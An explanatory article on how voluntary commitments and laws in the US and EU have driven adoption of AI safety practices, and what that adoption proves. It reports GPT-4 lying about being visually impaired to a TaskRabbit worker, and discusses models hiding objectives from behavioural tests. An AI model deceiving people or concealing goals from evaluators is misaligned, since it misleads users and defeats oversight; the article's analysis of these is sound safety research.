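# Regulation and voluntary commitments as drivers of the adoption of AI safety techniques

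## The 2023 commitments, the EU code and the state laws

AI safety techniques are methods for finding out what harm an AI model could do and making that harm less likely. Since 2023 governments have pressed the companies that build the most capable models to use several of them: adversarial testing, public documentation, protection of the model against theft, and written plans for severe risks. Governments first asked for voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company to a government that carry no legal penalty of their own. Binding rules followed in the European Union, and then in California, New York and Illinois.

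Nearly every large developer now tests its models in this way and publishes documents about them, and governments asked for both. This may reflect technical progress, meaning that the techniques have become better at finding or preventing harm. It may instead reflect procedural convergence, meaning that companies now follow the same steps and publish the same kinds of documents while the results have stayed much the same. Counting the companies that have adopted a practice cannot distinguish between the two. Any claim that a rule made a difference has to start with what governments asked for, whom they asked, and from what date.

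### The practices

Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, for example by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests more narrowly whether the model could give someone real help in causing severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Developers report the results in a model card, a published document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A system card also covers the product around the model. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy that defines risk thresholds and sets out what the developer will do when a model reaches one, such as holding the model back until it has better protections.

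A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. They place others around it, such as a classifier (a separate program that screens conversations for misuse) or limits on who gets access. Securing the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) also matters, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the outer safeguards.

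Training a model to behave well is therefore separate from testing it, reporting on it and securing it. A developer could red-team diligently, publish a candid system card and guard its weights closely, and still have a model that behaves badly. Most of what governments have written concerns testing, disclosure and risk management, and leaves the choice of training method to the developer. If such rules change how models behave, they do so indirectly, because developers fix the faults that tests reveal or because companies want to avoid publishing bad results.

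### The instruments in order of date

| Instrument | Date | Who it covers | What it asks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July and September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | 16 companies | Eight promises, including red-teaming, public reports and protection of weights | No penalty of their own |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; rescinded January 2025 | Federal agencies and, through them, developers above 10^26 operations | Guidance and testing by agencies; reports from developers | Binding until rescission |
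| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 later | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | No penalty of their own |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Enacted June 2024; duties from August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most advanced | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most advanced, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Binding |
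| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Companies that sign | Detailed ways of meeting the act's duties | Voluntary means of showing compliance with a binding law |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Binding |
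| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force January 2027 | The same thresholds | Similar duties, faster incident reports, registration with the state | Binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; in force in stages, January 2027 and January 2028 | The same thresholds | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits | Binding |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | No penalty of its own |

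### Promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

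*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House text that the first seven companies accepted, is most specific on red-teaming. The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would test every major public release within scope. They were to pay particular attention to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, what a model can do with access to tools or physical systems, its capacity to copy itself, and bias and discrimination. They promised to store unreleased weights securely, restrict access to staff whose job requires it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. They also promised to reward outsiders who report faults, to add watermarks or provenance data to AI-generated audio and images, and to publish a report on each significant new model. The commitments use the term "transparency reports" for these documents, and California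 later defined that term in law.

The remaining promises are much harder to check. The companies said they would share information about risks through some forum, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. The text therefore did not call for red-teaming or public reports on any model that customers could already use when the companies signed, and it might never call for them from a signatory that built nothing stronger than GPT-4. If the same limit applied to the companies that signed in September, it may have required little of firms such as Adobe or Palantir, whose main business was not building frontier models.

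The announcement also provided no way of enforcing the promises, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The firm saw one indirect route to enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has treated a company's failure to keep its public promises as deceptive. The companies intended the commitments to stand only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

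President Biden built on the promises with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to submit reports, including the results of red-team tests. It also set deadlines for other federal bodies. By July 2024, the White House reported, the new AI Safety Institute had issued draft guidelines on testing models for misuse, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI, and the Department of Energy had expanded its facilities for evaluating models. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The computing threshold in most state bills derives from the order, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, foreign and industry texts through June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International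 Studies, a Washington think-tank.

### Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists several signatories from outside the United States, including Mistral AI, the Gulf organisations G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Asian companies Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and CSIS counts 20 signatories.

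Each of these companies also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models and stating the thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields. The companies were to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

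The Seoul promise not to deploy is the most demanding in any of these voluntary texts, but each company sets its own thresholds. CSIS cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic decided in April 2026 to offer only to a limited set of vetted organisations because it was good at finding weaknesses in software. That decision was consistent with the Seoul promise, but no authority could have compelled it, and another company might have decided differently.

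### The EU AI Act and its code

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. CSIS describes two tiers of duties. Providers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the European AI Office designates as posing a "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

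The act states the duties of the upper tier in broad terms, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A provider may show compliance with the act in other ways, but signing the code brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few whose models pose a systemic risk.

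The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. Five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) were among the first seven to make the White House promises, and IBM and Cohere joined in the second round. The other 14 are Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, WRITER, ServiceNow, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, Apple and Nvidia had also made the White House promises but are not on the list.

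The number of signatures is a poor measure of how far safety practices have spread. Most of the 21 signatories, such as the Italian telecommunications company Fastweb, probably train no models that the safety and security chapter governs. Meta did not sign, but the act binds providers whether they sign or not.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a law for frontier models, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as on developers, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. On 29 September 2025 he signed a lighter successor, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety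 framework, and issue a transparency report that includes a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it was amended on 27 March 2026. CSIS reports that between the first version and the last, lawmakers removed a ban on deploying high-risk models, whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside audits, and adopted California's thresholds. The New York act still requires more than California's in some respects. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours,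 and large developers must also register with a new state office and submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models (quarterly, under current guidance). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The act uses the same two thresholds and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits. The Paypers reports that the whole act takes effect in 2027, but a breakdown by duty in the National Law Review says that only the disclosure statements and a ban on false statements start in January 2027, while the frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incident reports start in January 2028. The same breakdown lists a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while CSIS, whose analysis only covers the period before the signing, lists 15 days.

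The three states' laws target a small class of disasters, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as chemical or biological weapons, cyber-attacks, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The EU code also covers risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation of the public. The European threshold applies to more models, too. Using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. It concluded that only xAI and OpenAI would fall under SB 53. That count is likely too low, since it depends on outside estimates of training runs. The Paypers names Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the companies that must register in New York.

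According to CSIS, the most ambitious state bills failed, and the ones that became law mirror what the industry was already doing. CSIS also found that many of the same people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the code's transparency group and a co-author of the policy report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Because of this overlap, the agreement of nine texts that developers should write and publish a safety framework does not amount to nine independent findings that frameworks work. Where a law requires what a company already did, the company's compliance is weak evidence that the law changed anything.

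Analysts disagree about whether disclosure is enough. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. CSIS considers the measures that everyone accepts to be a lowest common denominator, and sees a growing case for a legal duty to hold back dangerous models. The answer depends largely on whether publishing a plan puts enough pressure on a developer to carry it out, and on whether the plan is any good.

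### The 2026 accord and the dispute over federal law

The White House returned to voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first seven signatories in 2023, did not sign. The accord sets out four layers of control. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment and ensure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess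 them, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

The accord comes closer than the 2023 White House commitments to addressing how models are trained. It asks companies to monitor alignment, meaning that a model pursues what its developer intends, but does not tell them how to achieve it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor and no single method of testing. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, so the accord asks for less disclosure than the 2023 commitments did. Its signatories said that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

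Over the same period the Trump administration tried to override state AI laws, but Congress has so far passed no statute doing so. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Informal pressure had a more immediate effect in Utah, where a frontier AI bill with the same computing threshold as California's died in the state senate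 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began to rework the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. At a panel on 1 December, which Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the head of a technology trade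 group still argued for a harmonised national standard. The Utah bill's sponsor objected even to a three-year bar on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

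## What the adoption of a safety technique can show

When most companies in an industry adopt a safety technique, observers tend to conclude that it works. This reasoning is fairly sound when companies are free to choose. Red-teaming, for example, costs money and can delay a release, so a company that keeps paying for it presumably benefits from it. The evidence is stronger if several competitors separately make the same decision. A legal requirement undermines this reasoning, because companies must then use the technique whether or not they benefit from it.

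### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can put a size on the loss. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds that the technique works, after a company adopts it = odds beforehand × (probability of adoption if it works ÷ probability of adoption if it does not)

Suppose, for illustration, that a company under no outside pressure adopts a technique with probability 0.7 if it works and 0.2 if it does not. Seeing the company adopt it then multiplies the odds that the technique works by 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5. An observer who started at even odds (50%) should move to odds of 3.5 to 1 (78%). Now suppose that a law requires the technique, and a company adopts it with probability 0.95 if it works and 0.90 if it does not. The multiplier falls to 1.06, and the same observer should move only from 50% to 51%.

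A voluntary commitment probably falls between these cases, since a company that refuses to sign damages its reputation but is not fined. With probabilities of 0.85 and 0.60, the multiplier would be 1.42, which would raise even odds to 59%.

Counting more companies provides only limited extra evidence. On these figures, about 23 adoptions under the law shift the odds as much as one made freely. Even this estimate assumes that the companies decide independently, but in practice they watch each other closely.

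A legal requirement to use a technique might itself be evidence of success if lawmakers tend to choose techniques that work. That evidence would rest on the lawmakers' judgement instead of the companies'. But CSIS found that the state laws mostly mirror existing industry practice, so treating the law and the earlier adoption as separate signs of success would count much of the same evidence twice.

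Even when companies adopt a technique freely, its adoption has limits as evidence. Companies adopt what is useful to them, and a technique that prevents embarrassing headlines may do little to prevent severe harm. Adoption also doesn't show that a technique has improved. If red-teaming found the same share of faults in 2026 as in 2023, its spread to every developer might make the public safer, but the technique itself would not have improved.

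### Why companies come to look alike

Organisations often adopt practices because outsiders expect them to, even where no law applies. Meyer and Rowan gave the classic account of this in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes on paper) from its daily work, and argued that organisations adopt structures that society regards as proper and rational. Doing so brings legitimacy, which brings money and protection from blame. For example, a business needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the ban.

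Meyer and Rowan argued that when the expected structure suits an organisation's actual work badly, the organisation keeps the two separate, which they called decoupling. A decoupled organisation has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. It also tends to describe its activity instead of its results. In their example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

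Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders find the output hard to judge. The education a school provides, for example, is harder to inspect than a car. AI safety work is similar, since a disaster that did not happen leaves little trace and outsiders cannot readily tell whether a safety team was good or lucky. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who believe in the formal structure may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether the overall effect was good or bad.

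DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field become more alike. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as the state. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy peers that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next.

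AI developers probably face all three pressures. Governments press them directly. Nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so a competitor's published framework makes a convenient template. Some of the same experts helped write several of the European and American texts. Only the coercive pressure depends on a government, so developers might have converged on similar procedures without any rule.

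The evidence for this theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) reviewed the research in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* and found that most studies assume organisations in a field grow alike and few test this. One study found that British public bodies largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice. Another found that American college programmes became less alike as the field matured. Researchers also disagree about which features ought to converge, so after three decades Boxenbaum and Jonsson still found it difficult to say how well the evidence supports the claim. Similar safety documents across the industry are therefore consistent with procedural convergence but do not establish it.

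### Two kinds of decoupling

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, divided decoupling into a gap between policy and practice and a gap between means and ends. A developer that promises outside red-teaming for every major release but skips it for some has a policy-practice gap. A developer that runs every test it promised, using tests that miss the methods real attackers use, has a means-ends gap. Bromley and Powell considered the means-ends gap more common and more consequential. They warned that organisations trying to monitor work whose effects are unclear build ever more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their main goals.

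A well-known example of the policy-practice gap comes from corporate finance. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* examines large American corporations in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they were under outside pressure to show that they kept their managers under control. Many announced programmes to buy back their own shares. Some carried the programmes out, while others left them largely symbolic. Investors could not tell from an announcement alone which companies would follow through.

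Such gaps can arise without any plan to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or unintended. Similarly, a large AI developer's policy team could write a careful framework that its product team has never read.

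Rules that make compliance easier to check may also make compliance less likely to achieve its purpose. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, made this argument about sustainability standards, such as the labels on timber, coffee and fish. Outsiders cannot easily see what a certified producer does or trace its effects, so the bodies that run the standards write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. This makes cheating harder, but it leaves producers less room to adapt to local conditions, and a producer that follows every rule may still miss the goal. The argument is conceptual, and Wijen did not test it on AI, but it suggests a difficulty for AI rules. An inspector could easily check that a developer had run a fixed list of test questions, but the list would soon fail to cover what new models can do.

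Governments may sometimes settle for appearances too. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* describes officials who promote a practice while silently expecting others to adopt it only for show. There is no evidence that the White House had this expectation for its 2023 commitments, but with promises as vague as prioritising research on societal risks, it would be hard to tell real adoption from adoption for show.

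### The case for rules

The adoption of a safety technique can do good even when observers learn little from it. If a law required every hospital to use an effective vaccine, observers would learn almost nothing about the vaccine from the hospitals' compliance, but the compliance would still save lives.

Rules can get companies to do safety work they would otherwise skip. A developer bears the cost of its safety tests, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products. A developer that tests thoroughly may also fall months behind rivals that do not. Companies might therefore rarely use a technique that works, and the worked example's 0.7 probability of adoption might be far too high. If the probability were 0.25 for a technique that works and 0.20 for one that does not, seeing a company voluntarily adopt a technique would raise the probability that it works only from 50%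 to 56%. People would then learn little about the technique from a mandate, but the mandate would raise the share of companies using a working technique from 25% to 95%.

A rule could also create a market for evaluators. Once the audit duty in Illinois takes effect, audit firms will have customers every year, so they can hire specialists and build tools to use on many models. Evaluators have already grown without such a mandate. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute and the independent groups METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI have all expanded their testing of models before release, through voluntary access. It also cites tests by Apollo and OpenAI as evidence that better access improves elicitation, the tester's ability to draw out what a model can do. A law that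 guaranteed such access might improve the technique as well as spread it.

The argument that rules induce innovation comes from environmental economics. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed pollution rules push firms to find improvements they had overlooked, and that the gains can offset some or all of the cost of complying. Sceptics replied that such profitable improvements should be rare, because firms already have a strong incentive to look for them.

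Later evidence supports part of the argument. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), found that American industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but found little sign that they produced more patents. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), a study of the scrubbers that remove sulphur dioxide from power plant smoke, is more useful for judging AI rules. When the law only required new plants to install scrubbers, inventors made them cheaper to run but hardly better at removing pollution. The 1990 act let plants trade emission permits, which rewarded them for each extra ton removed, and new inventions then did improve removal.

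Most AI rules, like the earlier scrubber law, require procedures and seldom reward better results. If the analogy holds, they are more likely to bring cheaper testing and faster paperwork than safer models. The analogy is imperfect, though, because AI developers have no instrument that measures safety the way a power plant can measure the sulphur leaving its chimney.

Formal compliance can also turn into real change over time. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a 1992 study by Lauren Edelman of American equal-employment law, which found that employers changed their formal structures first and their practice later, even though they had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. Voluntary standards have a mixed record. Wijen lists studies of sustainability standards that found improvement, only a modest effect, no effect, or a negative one. He adds that the standards perform better when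 legislation or other arrangements complement them, which gives some support for following the White House promises with binding law.

### Three tests

To separate these explanations, it helps to ask whether a practice started or changed after the rule, whether a measured outcome improved, and whether the practice continues when it is burdensome.

The timing test helps avoid crediting a rule with what companies were already doing. The date a rule was proposed matters as well as the date it took effect, because companies sometimes act early when they expect a rule. Comparing companies with developers outside the rule is also useful, but the comparison will be rough because so few companies train models above 10^26 operations. Companies under the same rule may also differ. For example, researchers have given the White House signatories uneven scores.

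The outcome test needs a result closely related to the harm, such as the share of attacks that get past a safeguard, the hours a skilled attacker needs to break it, or the share of planted faults that a red team finds. Hours of testing and pages of documentation measure only effort.

A company shows more about its commitment to a safety practice by holding back a profitable model than by publishing a document it would have written anyway, because a company that adopted the practice for appearances would be unlikely to give up the revenue. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos is evidence of this kind, although a limited release may also have had commercial advantages. Written commitments seem less durable. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that 75% of the changes traced between versions of companies' safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. Some of those commitments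 may have been impractical, so a weaker text does not always mean weaker safety.

If companies change a practice after a rule takes effect but outcomes stay flat, that suggests they have converged only on procedure. If outcomes improve just as much at companies the rule doesn't cover, the technique probably progressed for other reasons. If companies drop a practice under deadline pressure, they aren't consistently following their policy, even if the technique works well when they use it.

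### Safety scores that rise with capability

The outcome test fails if the chosen score improves for reasons unrelated to safety work. Models have become much more capable since 2023, so any safety score that rises with general ability would have gone up regardless of the rules.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine. To do this they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the dimension along which the models differ most, which here accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely that ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical,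 while a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
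| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

General benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with general benchmarks therefore provides little information that they don't. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. They called presenting gains in capability as gains in safety "safetywashing", and preferred to look for differential progress, in which a technique improves safety more than everything else.

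The choice of formula can decide the matter. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which breaks down into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models, while a measure based on the first part alone correlated at 20.1%.

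Ren and colleagues thought safetywashing was most pronounced when companies faced public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, but they did not measure this. If a law requires developers to publish safety results but lets them choose the benchmarks, they can report scores that any larger model would improve. The paper gives an example in which no law required reporting. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of unambiguous questions as a control. Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a safety measure, although the scores correlated with capability at 76.8%.

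A safety property can still matter when its benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits users, but the score cannot show that a safety technique caused the gain. Ren and colleagues pointed out that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good. Their results also describe the models of 2024, and they advised researchers to reassess benchmarks as training methods change. Some tests become less useful over time. The creators of ANLI, a language test, built it from examples that fooled the best models of the time, but by 2024 its scores correlated with capability at 81.5%.

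Resistance to jailbreaks is one of the better measures of the practices that governments asked for. In 2024, greater capability alone did not make models resistant, so a large improvement since then would probably reflect work on safeguards, provided that testers keep their attacks up to date. The clearest way to measure a safeguard's effect is to run the same attacks on one model with and without it. Tests of dangerous knowledge should be interpreted differently, because a more capable model usually knows more about weapons. A worse score may mean that the test is measuring that knowledge correctly.

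More recently, Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 governance instruments and argued that many of them, including the EU AI Act and SB 53, now call for evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing is about as likely to pass as a model without one, so a pass barely changes the odds that a hidden objective exists. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability. For hidden objectives they want evidence from inside the model, for example from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They cite one experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to provide this evidence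 alone, and outside evaluators rarely have the access to a model's internals that the methods require.

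## Which practices existed before the rules

The timing test depends on knowing what companies did before a rule arrived. The key date is July 2023 for the White House commitments and the summer of 2025 for the EU code and California's SB 53. At both points, the leading developers already followed at least some of the practices that governments then asked for. It is much less clear how much more the rules led them to do, because almost nobody measured company practice beforehand.

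### Testing before July 2023

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities and published a system card for it before signing the White House commitments, which list GPT-4 among the models already released. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes one test from the system card. GPT-4 tried to hire a person through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When asked whether it was a bot, it claimed to be a person with impaired vision.

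Observers at the time assumed that the commitments overlapped with existing practice. The law firm Slaughter and May commented in 2023 that the seven companies were presumably already red-teaming their models before release, and that the commitment didn't specify what the testing would involve or who would do it. The firm also noted that several of them already published some information about their models but withheld the rest. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged that the companies might already be following most of the guidelines. It added that the administration had worked out the terms in consultation with technology leaders. Companies that help write their own commitments are likely to promise what they already do or plan to do.

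These remarks are informed opinion about the seven companies that signed first. There is less reason to assume that Adobe or Salesforce had a red-teaming programme in the summer of 2023.

### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what the signatories did. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to a passage of the White House text, and scores 16 companies yes or no on whether public evidence shows they did what each passage describes. For example, the four indicators for the promise to prioritise research on societal risks are whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

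Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They gathered blog posts, model cards, technical reports and policies by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

Two of the authors scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the others by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each answered "yes" to about half of the questions at random would also agree about half of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between scorers, corrects for this:

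kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) ≈ (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0 means scorers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The estimate of 0.51 assumes that each scorer answered "yes" about as often as "yes" appears in the final results. At that level of agreement, a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

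The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring companies is far larger than that. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple met four (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3% according to the results section of the published paper, which matches the full table of scores. The paper's abstract gives 54%, and the abstract on the journal's web page gives 52%.

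| Commitment | Average score | Some of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies make neither |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared non-public information with the government |
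| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven documented internal testing, eight external testing, and two covered every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protection of model weights | 17% or 23% | One company described an insider-threat programme for its models |

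The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) scored an average of 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum is an industry association that promotes the safe development of frontier AI. It publishes technical reports, partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, and these reports may be one reason its members follow similar procedures.

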